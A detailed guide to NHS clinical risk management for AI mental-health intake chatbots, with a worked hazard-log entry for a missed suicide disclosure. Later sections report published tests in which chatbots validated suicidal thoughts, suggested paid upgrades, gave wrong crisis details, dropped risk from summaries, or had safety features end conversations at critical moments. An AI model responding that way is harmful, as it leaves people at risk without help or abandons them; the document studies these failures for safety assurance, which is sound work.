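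The executive lead, who in that trust is the director of nursing, decides whether to deploy the chatbot. A separate group, chaired by the chief clinical information officer, approves buying, changing and removing systems. The clinical safety officer cannot launch the chatbot alone and does not control the budget or the rota, so an officer who concludes that the service needs a clinician on Saturdays has to persuade someone else to pay for one.

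Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* places accountability for clinical safety with the organisation's top management, as in other safety-critical industries, and not with the officer, as people often suppose. An executive may therefore decide to deploy against the officer's advice. The officer should put their recommendation and reasons in writing, so that the executive cannot later treat their signature on the hazard log as agreement to the launch.

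#### Part-time, contracted-out and commercially pressed officers

Many clinical safety officers do this work alongside other duties. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups were concerned that officers' skills and support vary between organisations, and NHS England then consulted on forms of help that included "protected time for safety activities". An officer with half a day a week can read and sign a manufacturer's report, but it takes far longer to run a workshop with intake staff, test the connection to the record system and chase the manufacturer for missing evidence.

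There are also too few officers. 8fold Governance's *Expert insights clinical safety in demand by regulators providers* describes a shortage of trained and suitably experienced people in the NHS, so officers must decide which systems most need their attention. 8fold is a consultancy that sells clinical safety officers' services, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage, but its account fits what the focus groups reported.

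Contracting out the clinical safety officer role can bring in more experience than a small provider could employ. However, an outside officer may never meet the administrator who opens the chatbot's reports, and their contract may end once the chatbot is live. If the same consultancy writes the safety case and supplies the officer who approves it, nobody outside the consultancy has checked the work. A trust should also ask whether its consultancy works for the manufacturer.

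Commercial pressure falls mainly on the manufacturer's officer, whose employer loses money while a launch is delayed. A small company may give the role to a clinician founder, who would then be approving the product of a company in which they own shares. Neither standard can remove this conflict, but a trust can ask for evidence of how the company handles it, such as a release that the officer delayed or a feature that the officer had changed. If the officer has done neither over several releases of a chatbot, they have probably had little influence, because it is unlikely that none of those releases needed a delay or a change.

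The deploying organisation's officer faces different pressures, which come from waiting lists, savings targets and a launch date the board has already announced. 8fold Governance's *DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2* argues that officers too often carry the burden without visible support from senior leaders. It calls for a named executive to oversee clinical safety, and Birmingham's policy already names one.

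### Finding hazards and choosing controls

NHS England lists several ways to find hazards. In a functional failure analysis, the team takes each function of the product and works out what would happen if it failed, ran late or gave a wrong result. In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a group works through a series of "what if" questions. With a fishbone diagram, the team starts from a harm and traces its possible causes.

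Who takes part probably matters more than which method they use. The manufacturer's engineers can ask what happens if a patient writes about suicide in slang that was rare in the model's training data. But perhaps only the service's administrators know that referrals with a mistyped NHS number go to a separate list, which a colleague checks on Thursdays. If one of those referrals contains a disclosure about suicide, the patient could wait six days even if the software works perfectly.

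The search for hazards has to cover how people might misuse the product, as well as the setting and procedures in which they use it. With an intake chatbot, the most foreseeable misuse is that someone in crisis treats a referral form as a way of getting help that night. The manufacturer may never have intended this, but the patient sees questions on an NHS page about how they feel and gets replies to what they type.

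A chatbot may also contain another company's software, such as a large language model. Makers of such general products have rarely assessed them for use in healthcare, so DCB0129 requires the chatbot's manufacturer to consider any third-party product it builds in. The trust should check that the manufacturer has done this and that the contract requires the manufacturer to update its safety case when the other company changes the model.

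The team records each hazard in the hazard log with a risk score and compares the score with the criteria in its plan. If the risk is too high, the team adds controls and scores it again. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The manufacturer can build controls into the product, for instance by showing crisis numbers as soon as a patient mentions suicide. The service usually cannot alter the software, so it relies on settings, training, rotas and written procedures. These are weaker than controls in the code in that they depend more on staff. For example, a rota provides no cover on a bank holiday unless somebody has filled it.

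### The clinical safety case report

NHS England expects the safety case to be a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe for release". The safety case report sets out that case at a particular point, such as launch.

Suppose a service claims that whenever a patient discloses a risk to the chatbot, a clinician will know within one working day. Four things must then go right:

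1. The software recognises the disclosure.
2. It sends a flag.
3. The flag appears in a system that staff use.
4. A clinician opens it in time.

The manufacturer can provide evidence for the first two steps. The third needs a test with the service's own record system, and the fourth depends on the service's staffing. If each step works 98% of the time and failures are independent, only about 92% of disclosures reach a clinician in time (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). A report that gives only the 98% for the first step omits the evidence for the other three.

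The service's report must therefore start where the manufacturer's report ends, which is normally the point at which the software delivers a flag. Problems arise when each organisation assumes that the other has dealt with this handover, for example with what happens to a flag if the record system is down for maintenance.

### Approval and release

Once the officer has approved the report, top management at the manufacturer decides whether to release the product for sale or release a new version, and top management at the trust decides whether to open the chatbot to patients. These executives are also approving the residual risk, so they need to see it described in plain terms. A director of nursing can decide whether to accept "A flag raised on Friday evening will wait until Monday", but learns very little from "Residual risk: acceptable".

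NHS England also reviews some products before launch. Its supplier standard, *Clinical Safety*, which took effect in July 2026, covers products sold through certain national contracts, including those for general practice and community pharmacy. The supplier must submit its plan, hazard log and safety case report to NHS England's Clinical Safety Group, which reviews them before issuing a "Clinical Authority to Release". A supplier without a clinical safety officer cannot pass. The group does not check whether the supplier has classified its product correctly under medical device law. A trust that buys an intake chatbot outside these contracts should not assume that NHS England has reviewed its safety documents.

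Official advice is less consistent on what to do if a manufacturer has no DCB0129 file. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters not to adopt a technology that fails to meet the standards. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust allows an exception if its own assessment finds that the benefits outweigh the risk and the executive lead authorises it, but warns that the trust may then have to produce the missing safety material itself. This exception is a poor option for a new chatbot, because the trust can't see how the manufacturer built or tested the model, though it may be workable for an old system whose faults staff already know.

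### One manufacturer's safety case, many services

A manufacturer with 50 NHS customers writes one safety case for a given version of its product, but each customer needs its own local assessment. The manufacturer must give every customer its clinical safety case report and tell them about any "transferred" controls, which are measures it relies on the customer to carry out.

Transferred controls are the most important part of the handover. A manufacturer may score the risk of a missed disclosure as acceptable because it assumes a clinician reads every report, flagged or not, within one working day. If a service reads only the flagged reports, that score is no longer valid for that service. The local officer has to find every such assumption and either make it true or score the risk again without it.

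It is less clear what else the manufacturer must share. 8fold Governance hopes that the revised standards will settle which documents a manufacturer has to provide and how to protect its intellectual property. The hazard log is the document most worth asking for, since the report may only summarise it, and a manufacturer should have a good reason for refusing to show it to a customer. Manufacturers that sell through the national contracts already have to submit their logs to NHS England. Manufacturers were also asked for the log, alongside the plan and the report, on the old DTAC form (NHS England, *Section C*).

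Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) makes examining the supplier's DCB0129 materials a separate step. This is sensible because a busy project team can easily record that the file has arrived and forget to read it.

### What to check in the manufacturer's file

| Item | What the officer should look for | An example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
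| Intended purpose | The same purpose as in the device registration and the adverts, and one that covers the trust's planned use | The file describes gathering information, but the trust plans to rank referrals by urgency |
| Excluded patients | Ages, languages and conditions that the manufacturer did not design or test for | The file covers adults, but the service accepts people aged 16 and 17 |
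| Test evidence | Who ran the tests, on which version, with how many disclosures and from what kinds of patient | The company's own staff wrote all the test messages |
| Known limits | Specific failures that the manufacturer has found or expects | The file has a general warning that AI can make mistakes and nothing else |
| Controls the service must run | Each control in enough detail to carry out, with a time limit | "The service should monitor flags" |

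Test evidence needs the closest reading, because a perfect result on a small test doesn't rule out a serious rate of failure. If the manufacturer tested the chatbot on 100 messages that contained a disclosure and it flagged all 100, the true rate of missed disclosures could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service where 500 patients a year make a disclosure, the chatbot could miss up to 15 of them. If only ten of the test messages came from people writing in a second language, the rate for that group could be as high as 26%.

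The officer should also ask how the test messages were worded. People who write test disclosures tend to state them plainly ("I want to kill myself"), while patients may hint, joke, or mention a stock of tablets when asked about sleep. Results from real referrals are better evidence, provided a clinician has read the conversations the software did not flag.

If the file excludes a group that the service treats, the trust can send those patients to another referral route, ask the manufacturer for evidence, or do the testing itself. Age is a good first check because NICE's recommendation covers people aged 16 and over, but only some Talking Therapies services accept 16- and 17-year-olds.

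### Questions only the service can answer

A manufacturer can explain what its chatbot does with a disclosure at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, but it can't know who will be there to receive it. A service that reads flags from nine to five, Monday to Friday, covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week (24%). A flag that arrives at 5:05 p.m. on a Friday waits almost 64 hours. The service has to decide whether to extend its hours, send the patient to a crisis line in the meantime, or close the chatbot when nobody is reading flags. Closing it would remove one of the product's main attractions, since NICE counts round-the-clock access among the innovative features of these tools.

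The service needs enough staff during its opening hours. If the chatbot makes referral easier, more people may refer themselves, but the team that reads reports may not have grown. The local assessment should estimate how many flags to expect in a normal week and in a busy one, and name who will read them when the usual person is ill.

According to NICE, Wysa's assistant creates a patient record automatically "when relevant data fields exist", so the officer needs to find out which fields the local system has and where an answer goes if its field is missing. Staff can test this before launch by completing a referral as an invented patient, typing a disclosure in a free-text box, and looking for it on the screen that the clinician will use. They should repeat the test with a duplicate record, a wrong date of birth and an unfinished referral.

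NICE's external assessors noted that people with low motivation or cognitive difficulties may disengage before finishing a referral, and low motivation is common in depression. Someone might disclose suicidal thoughts and then close the browser before submitting the referral. The trust must know whether anybody will see what they wrote and whether it will already have their phone number.

Risks also vary with the local population. NICE's committee heard that chatbots may misinterpret people who speak English as an additional language, and that people experiencing domestic violence or insecure housing may avoid digital services over worries about confidentiality. A service in an area where many residents speak Bengali or Polish cannot rely on an assessment from an area where almost everybody speaks English as a first language. It should ask local patients and interpreters to try the chatbot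 before launch.

The trust must also keep other ways to access the service, because NICE judged the products low risk partly on the basis that these existed. A service that introduces a chatbot and then cuts its phone line's hours removes one of the conditions for that judgement. If the hazard log lists the phone line as a control, a manager who wants to cut it should have to speak to the clinical safety officer first.

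When several providers buy together, one can assess the product for the group. The others still have to make sure it meets the requirements, and each provider has to answer the questions about hours, staff and patients for its own service.

### DTAC and NICE's conditions in procurement

A trust should ask for a completed DTAC form before it buys. The form covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product works with other systems), and usability and accessibility. The current version dates from 24 February 2026 and has 25% fewer questions than the last. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works*, last edited in June 2026, says manufacturers and buyers should have stopped using the old form before 6 April. *Event roundup DTAC reform*, from the technology trade association techUK, calls the new form Version 2 and adds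 that procurements already using the old form did not need to restart. An old form may therefore be acceptable for a purchase that began before April, but not for a new one.

The manufacturer fills in the form and updates it for each version of the product. The trust then assesses it. A senior clinician is accountable for the clinical safety part, and a clinical safety officer or safety engineer gives expert advice. The same applies to free trials. NHS England tells buyers to record the product, the version number and the result, which makes it possible to notice later if patients are no longer using the chatbot the trust assessed.

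DTAC cannot replace the manufacturer's safety case, because NHS England removed some questions that overlap with medical device law when it revised the form, including in the clinical safety section. It wants to remove more for devices in Class IIa and above. Passing DTAC also does not meet the trust's own duties under DCB0160. NHS England warns that products for Talking Therapies may have to meet other standards that DTAC does not cover. A trust can ask for more evidence on these, but should not write its own version of the form.

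NICE's 2025 guidance makes DTAC approval a condition of using Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant. The companies must also contact NICE every year to confirm they are generating the evidence it asked for, and NICE may change or withdraw the guidance if they fail to. The three-year period for generating evidence ends in July 2028, and NICE advises services to consider this when negotiating contract length. NICE made no recommendation on a third product, AskFirst, because its maker supplied no information.

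No central body grants "DTAC approval". Each buyer makes its own assessment, and NHS England does not endorse any third-party certification scheme, although it is considering one of its own. A company that calls its chatbot "DTAC approved" may mean only that another trust or a consultancy accepted the form. The trust should ask who carried out the assessment, when, and for which version.

A trust also has to budget for this work. NICE's clinical experts warned that the costs of digital safety assurance can be significant, and its committee had little information about them. An exploratory analysis for NICE found that, even if it saved no time, either chatbot would be cost-effective if it gave each patient an extra 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines length and quality of life). At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, that benefit is worth £6, roughly the price of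 one referral through Limbic Access. But the analysis included only the licence cost. If a service takes 5,000 chatbot referrals and spends £10,000 on safety work each year, that work adds £2 to the cost of each referral.

### Why ISO 14971 does not replace DCB0129

A manufacturer whose chatbot is a medical device will usually have a risk management file under ISO 14971 and may offer it in place of a DCB0129 file. The ISO file is a good starting point because both standards require the manufacturer to identify hazards, evaluate and control risks, and report any that remain.

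ISO 14971 would still leave gaps for the trust. It doesn't oblige the manufacturer to share its risk management file with customers, only to disclose the residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling. A trust would learn that the chatbot can miss disclosures, but might not see how the company estimated how often this happens. The standard requires a suitable clinician to take part in the work, but not a clinical safety officer to lead it and approve the result. It is mainly a standard for manufacturers, so it has no counterpart to DCB0160, which covers the service that receives the product.

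A DCB0129 file cannot replace the ISO file either. For example, only the ISO assessment covers the risk that reading distressing messages all day could harm the staff who use the product.

The AI and Digital Regulations Service says manufacturers can combine the two sets of documents or keep them separate, but notes that separate files make gaps easier to spot and are easier to share with the NHS. A trust that receives a combined file should ask the manufacturer to show where it meets each DCB0129 requirement.

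### Signs that a safety case is only paperwork

A safety case can contain every required document and still have had no effect on the service. Templates make it easier to produce a safety case like this. The *DCB0160 clinical safety case report* from Concentric Health, which makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment, is a template for a local report, with blanks for the healthcare organisation's name. It is a reasonable starting point because it requires approval by the organisation's own safety officer before deployment and a yearly review. But a trust could fill in the blanks in ten minutes and have a document that looks complete.

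Several things should make a reader suspicious:

- The local hazard log contains the manufacturer's hazards and no others. A service that has really looked will have found something about its own rota, record system or patients.
- The report carries a later date than the launch. Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?* notes that the officer's role is not meant to be "nominal or retrospective", and neither is the assessment.
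- Controls have no owner. "Staff will receive training" is an intention until someone's name and a date are beside it.
- Every risk starts high and ends just inside the acceptable range, with the same two or three controls each time.
- The version number in the safety case differs from the one on the DTAC form, or from the one that patients are using.
- Nobody who reads the chatbot's reports took part in the hazard workshop.
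- The assessment changed nothing about the product, the settings, the staffing or the launch date.

None of these proves that the chatbot is unsafe. A well-designed product with a sensible team may do no harm despite a poor file, and two trusts may use the same wording for the same hazard because they share a good template. The quickest way to find out is to test one control in practice. If, according to the log, a duty clinician checks the flags at nine every Saturday, the officer can send a test disclosure on Friday night and see whether anyone phones after the check.

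## Writing the hazard log, with a missed suicide disclosure as the example

The risk scores in a hazard log attract the most attention, but they mean little unless the team has first described the hazard precisely.

### Hazard, cause, effect and control

NHS staff often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, according to White's (2019) thesis, *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*. White, a safety engineer who was also the business lead for DCB0160, quotes a workshop participant who said, "the NHS has always worked in 'risks': I don't know what a hazard is."

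For a chatbot that misses a suicide disclosure, the terms work like this:

- **Cause:** the software does not recognise what the person's words mean.
- **Hazard:** the disclosure reaches no clinician.
- **Effect:** the person waits for weeks without help and dies by suicide.
- **Control:** a measure that makes the hazard less likely, or makes it less likely to end in harm.

Risk is the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. The log has to describe what the chatbot and the service could do, or fail to do, that would leave a suicidal person worse off. An entry headed "suicide risk" would be a poor start because many people are already suicidal when they open the chatbot.

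White distinguishes controls that prevent the hazard from controls that act between the hazard and the harm. Asking about suicide a second time can help prevent the hazard, since it gives the service another chance to learn of the danger. If nobody reads a disclosure, a crisis line number on every page may still help the person who made it. White adds that reducing the severity of harm from a health IT hazard is generally difficult. Most controls can therefore change only the likelihood of harm, which is usually harder to estimate than its severity.

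### The columns of the log

The columns in the template that Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust uses roughly follow the order of the work from left to right. The team gives the hazard a number, name and description, sets out its potential clinical impact, possible causes and existing controls, and scores the initial risk. It then lists additional controls under four headings (design, test, training and business process change) and scores the residual risk. The last columns give the remaining actions, their owner and the hazard's status.

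A hazard is "open" while the supplier still has actions to complete, "transferred" when only the trust's actions remain, and "closed" when both have finished. A closed hazard can still harm people, so a board cannot judge the remaining risk from the number of closed hazards.

### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

The five-point scales that accompany the two standards also appear in the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared care records. Severity depends on both the injury and the number of patients affected.

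| Severity | If it affects one patient | If it affects several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (not used) | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
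| Significant | Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset, inconvenience or negligible harm | (not used) |

The team finds the risk rating where the severity and likelihood meet.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
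|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: certain or almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High: very possible, and expected in most cases | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low: could happen, but usually will not | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low: negligible or nearly so | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce them. A 3 is undesirable and acceptable only when reducing it further is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. The wording varies a little between NHS documents. The *111 Referral Standard*, for example, also accepts a 2 where further reduction is impractical. The NHS's guidance on its record standards advises suppliers and local services to aim for 2 or lower.

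A hazard that could kill one person scores 2 only if the team rates its likelihood "very low", meaning negligible. "Low" and "medium" both score 3. A team under pressure to produce a 2 therefore has an incentive to write "very low", so a reader should check the evidence for that rating before anything else in the entry.

### A worked entry for an invented service

The service and figures in this example are invented. The service receives 10,000 referrals a year through a chatbot, and in 500 of them the person discloses an acute risk of suicide. The chatbot software flags 475 of those disclosures (95%) and misses the other 25, about one every two weeks.

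| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and name | H01: Disclosure of acute suicide risk reaches no clinician |
| Description | A person tells the chatbot about a current plan or intention to end their life, and no clinician learns of it before the first appointment |
| Potential clinical impact | The person gets no call or safety plan during a three-week wait, and could die or suffer a severe injury |
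| Possible causes | The software misreads the wording; the person only hints at their intention; the software fails to send a flag |
| Existing controls | Clinicians discuss risk at every first appointment; the chatbot is only for routine referrals |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood high, rating 4 |
| Additional controls: design | The software flags disclosures; everyone answers a fixed question about suicide; every page shows crisis contacts |
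| Additional controls: test | The team runs a set of test disclosures on each new version |
| Additional controls: training | Staff learn that a referral without a flag may still come from someone at risk |
| Additional controls: business process | A named clinician responds to each flag within an agreed time |
| Residual risk | Severity major, likelihood low, rating 3 |
| Actions and owner | Measure how many disclosures both the software and the fixed question miss; clinical lead |
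| Status | Transferred |

The likelihood in the risk matrix is the likelihood of harm, which is much lower than the likelihood of a missed disclosure because most people whose disclosure goes unread will survive. To score the entry, the team has to estimate how many will die, without good data.

Suppose one in 1,000 people whose disclosure goes unread dies during the wait, and a prompt call would have prevented the death. Without flags, 500 disclosures a year would go unread, leading to one death every two years on average. The team calls that "high", which gives a rating of 4, and the service cannot open. With the software's flags, 25 disclosures a year go unread and the average falls to one death in 40 years. The team calls that "medium", which gives a rating of 3.

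The team next considers the crisis contacts, which don't reduce the 25 missed disclosures but may help some of those people while they wait. The team has no figure for how many would call, so it records the control without changing the score. This is better than lowering the likelihood by a step only because the control sounds sensible.

Measuring likelihood in a different unit would have changed the rating far more than any of these controls. If the team scored the missed disclosure instead of the resulting harm, the same 25 cases could produce a 2, a 3 or a 5. The software misses a disclosure in 0.25% of all referrals, which a team could call "very low". It misses 5% of disclosures, which sounds "low", and it is almost certain to miss at least one over a year, which is "very high". The log should therefore state what the likelihood refers to, which here is a death at this service within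 a year.

### Adding a fixed question for everyone

The service's other main control is to ask everyone directly whether they are thinking of ending their life, with a set of answers to choose from. In 2019, *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* proposed detecting possible risk either from what people write or by asking them specific questions, then judging whether the risk is severe enough to refer them to a person.

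A chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 already asks one such question. Talking Therapies services do not typically collect the questionnaire at that stage, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, a study by a team that included Limbic Access's developers. The PHQ-9 question is too broad to single out acute risk, so the invented service adds a more specific one.

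In tests, the question identifies 80% of people at acute risk. If it also identifies 80% of the 25 people the software missed, 5 will still be missed. Using the same assumption as before, that would mean one death in 200 years, which the team calls "low". The rating is still 3 even though the question would cut missed disclosures by four-fifths, which is a good reason to put the numbers in the log beside the ratings.

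#### Why both controls may miss the same person

The figure of 5 holds only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the question is no more likely to miss a person the software missed than anyone else at risk. This is unlikely, because someone who hides their intentions while typing may also choose "not at all" when the chatbot asks. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, which describes a conversational intake system, warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully. People applying to Talking Therapies have a particular reason to hold back if they know that the service sends people with clear suicide plans elsewhere. Others may fear that someone will call the police or tell their family.

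Suppose 15 of the 25 people were hiding their intentions and only hinted at them, while the other 10 wrote openly in words the software did not understand. The fixed question catches 3 of the 15 and 9 of the 10. In total, it catches 12 of the 25 missed cases (48%) and leaves 13 undetected.

| Situation | Disclosures that reach no clinician in a year | Average time between deaths, if one in 1,000 dies | Rating |
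|---|---|---|---|
| No flags or fixed question | 500 | 2 years | 4 |
| Software flags 95% | 25 | 40 years | 3 |
| Fixed question added, failures independent | 5 | 200 years | 3 |
| Fixed question added, failures overlap as above | 13 | 77 years | 3 |
| Fixed question added, everyone missed hides it twice | 25 | 40 years | 3 |

The manufacturer's 80% could be correct even in the case where 13 people remain. The question would identify 400 of the 500 people if it identified 388 of the 475 the software flagged and 12 of the 25 the software missed. The team can learn very little from an overall result about the people who most need the second control, so it should ask for the result among those the software missed, even if there are few of them.

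On the other hand, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* suggests that users may disclose suicidal thoughts more freely to a chatbot than to a person. The fixed question could also do better than 80% among people whose English the software misread, especially if they can answer it in their own language.

The two controls can also share a technical fault. If the language model decides when to ask the question, a model that has misunderstood the conversation may skip it. If both controls send flags through the same connection, one outage stops both. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a design that avoids the first problem. US adults using Sona, a mental health chatbot, filled in the PHQ-9 as a fixed form, and the chatbot did not choose, word or score the questions. Another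 language model then read each finished conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts.

In the phase that used both methods, 133 of 650 people (20.5%) gave a positive answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question at the start. Over 30 days the system produced 284 alerts about 172 people, 50 of them from conversations. Clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 people. Everyone in this phase had at least mild symptoms and had joined a study, so a British service should not assume the same percentages. The clinicians assessed only people who had triggered an alert, so the study cannot show how many people both methods missed.

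### Does "initial risk" include existing controls?

The worked entry has an initial risk rating of 4, but another competent team could give the same entry a 3 or a 5. Safehand reports that people ask what counts as an existing control on all of the 25 or more courses it runs each year, and that the contents of these columns vary enormously between organisations.

The implementation guidance describes existing controls as measures that are "currently in place" and will stay in place after launch, and it includes them in the initial risk score. Safehand objects that this implies the additional controls are not yet in place, although the decision to launch depends on them. Once the additional controls are running, they too are "currently in place", so at the next review a team could move them into the existing controls column and lower the initial risk, when common sense suggests that new controls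 should lower the residual risk.

Safehand's own convention counts only the protections that the clinical setting and the product's intended purpose already provide, such as professional training and normal procedures, and treats everything else as an additional control. Safehand says this convention is common in other safety-critical industries, and the invented entry follows it.

| What the team counts as existing | Initial rating | Residual rating |
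|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the discussion of risk at the first appointment | 5 | 3 |
| Normal clinical practice and the limits of the chatbot's purpose | 4 | 3 |
| Everything already running, at a review one year after launch | 3 | 3 |

All three readings end at the same residual risk, so the dispute should not change the decision to launch, but it matters more later. In the last row, the rating is 3 both before and after the remaining controls, so the flags and the fixed question appear to achieve nothing. A manager who wants to shorten the referral form could conclude that the question is unnecessary. In the first row, the team appears to have reduced the risk by two levels, partly by taking credit for appointments that clinicians would have held anyway.

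Safehand's convention is the most useful of the three because the initial rating stays the same from year to year and the log continues to show how much each safeguard reduces the risk. White's account is compatible with it, since he defines initial risk as the level before any additional controls. But a trust cannot assume that its supplier uses the same convention. Each log should state its convention at the top, and nobody should compare a manufacturer's initial rating with a trust's until they have checked the conventions used in both logs.

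Adding one sentence to the template would settle most of this argument. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked whether any terms in the standards need clarifying, and it has said that it may be able to deliver revised guidance or templates quickly, ahead of longer-term changes.

### Other hazards for the chatbot's log

The invented service would also need entries for the problems below. Misread language and an unread inbox are, strictly speaking, causes of hazard H01, but they should have separate entries because they need different controls and owners.

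| Problem | How it could happen | What it could lead to | A control to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned conversation | The person discloses a plan and closes the browser, and the software sends only finished referrals | Nobody knows that the person made contact | Collect a phone number early, and send any flag at once |
| Harmful or invented reply | The model makes up a crisis number or agrees that things are hopeless | The person reaches no help or feels more hopeless | Use fixed replies, written by clinicians, after any disclosure |
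| Misread slang or second-language English | The manufacturer tested the software mainly on plain, fluent English | The software misses the disclosure | Test with local patients and interpreters, and translate the fixed question |
| Flag sent to an unread inbox | A member of staff leaves and the address stays the same | Several people at risk wait at the same time | Use a shared list with named cover, and alert a manager when a flag stays unopened |
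| Patient thinks a clinician is reading live | An NHS web page sends warm, immediate replies | The person waits for a clinician instead of calling for help | Explain before the first question, and again after a disclosure, that nobody is reading live |
| Summary omits risk | The model shortens a long conversation and drops one sentence | The clinician books a routine appointment | Copy the person's own words about risk into the top of the report |

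An unread inbox may be the most dangerous of these. The invented service receives about nine correct flags a week, so if nobody opens the inbox for a week, about nine people at acute risk are left waiting. More than one could die, which makes the severity "catastrophic". Even with a "low" likelihood, the risk rating is 4, which the service cannot accept. The software's misses are spread through the year and rate only 3.

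Better detection does not help if staff do not act on it. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (2022) describes a Danish study of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrests better than the call handlers did, but handlers who had its help did not improve significantly. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues suggest that the handlers may have lost trust in the software because of false alarms, or may already have been so good that they had little room to improve.

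The timing of the software's risk check is important when someone abandons a conversation. The second model in the Sona study read the transcript only after the conversation had ended. A service with a similar design needs to know how the software determines that a conversation has ended when someone stops typing. If the software waits an hour, a disclosure can go an hour before any clinician has a chance to see it.

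Published studies report several harmful chatbot replies. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* found that two companion chatbots responded to suicidal thoughts by suggesting a paid upgrade. Safeguards can also do harm. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, cites a study in which safety features ended conversations at critical moments. The log should record both the original hazard and the one created by the safeguard.

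The same review cites a study that found errors in 36% of documentation written by AI. Not all of those errors would hide a risk, but a clinician who reads only the summary cannot tell which ones do. Limbic Access partly addresses this by showing the patient's risk level near the start of its report. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, it also directs people at high acute risk to emergency services immediately and sends the service a "crisis alert". These measures help only if the software has recognised the risk.

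It is easy to tell people that nobody is reading their messages. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes websites that warned users that no human monitored the chatbot and gave them emergency contacts. An NHS intake chatbot needs more careful wording, because a clinician may well read the referral later. "Nobody is reading this now, but we will read it by 5 p.m. tomorrow" is more useful than a general disclaimer, provided it is true.

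### How chatbots respond to suicidal disclosures

Most published tests cover general-purpose and companion chatbots, which were not built to take NHS referrals. The results still show a safety team what kinds of failure to look for.

The systematic review found inadequate crisis detection in 21 of its 27 studies. This is a proportion of studies, as the review notes, and not a failure rate. In one of the largest tests, none of the 29 chatbots met the criteria for acceptably detecting and managing suicidal thoughts. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 48% of them failed to direct suicidal users to emergency services. Many others gave inaccurate details of those services, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. That review also describes research in which chatbots offered crisis resources in lower-risk cases but missed more obvious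 high-risk ones. A team therefore cannot assume that the 25 disclosures its software misses are the lower-risk ones.

Newer models do better in some respects, but they differ widely. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four chatbots the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first reply. Later in the conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines while also validating the suicidal thoughts, so a check that looked only for a crisis number would have passed its reply. Claude and GPT-5.5 performed better, but they still had what the study calls high-intensity harm rates of 8–12% and 10–23% respectively.

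A chatbot's instructions, as well as the choice of model, affect how it handles a suicide disclosure. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on three sets of messages about suicide and self-harm. Risky replies came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, along with refusals to engage. Telling the models that the person was expressing suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but it did not reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. A response protocol developed by clinicians consistently reduced both risk and refusals. This is good evidence for including such a protocol in the hazard log as a design control. It also means a company could change how its chatbot handles disclosures by editing a few paragraphs of instructions, without changing the model.

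What the person says affects the result too. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) took seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour from a meta-analysis and found that a model's performance depended on which of them the user expressed. An average detection rate can hide these differences. Suppose the invented service's software catches 98% of plain statements and 80% of hints. If one in six disclosures is a hint, it catches 95% overall and misses 25. In an area where half the disclosures are hints, the same software catches 89% and misses 55.

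### The weakness of likelihood scores

A team would normally check a likelihood score against experience, but deaths are too rare for that to work at a single service. Under the assumptions in the worked entry, a service with no flags would have one death every two years on average, so it would have about a 60% chance of getting through any given year without one. After a first year without a death, its managers could conclude that they had scored the risk too high. National reports don't help much either. White cites a review of 850 patient safety events involving health IT that organisations reported between 2005 and 2011, three of which resulted in death. It doesn't give the number of patients or uses, so a team cannot calculate a rate.

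Whether a risk seems negligible also depends on the size of the organisation. The invented service may see one death in 200 years as close to negligible. But if the manufacturer has 50 customers of the same size, and each misses 5 disclosures a year after both controls, the manufacturer should expect one death every four years. The trust and the manufacturer could reasonably choose different likelihoods for the same hazard in the same product, and the matrix cannot show that both are right.

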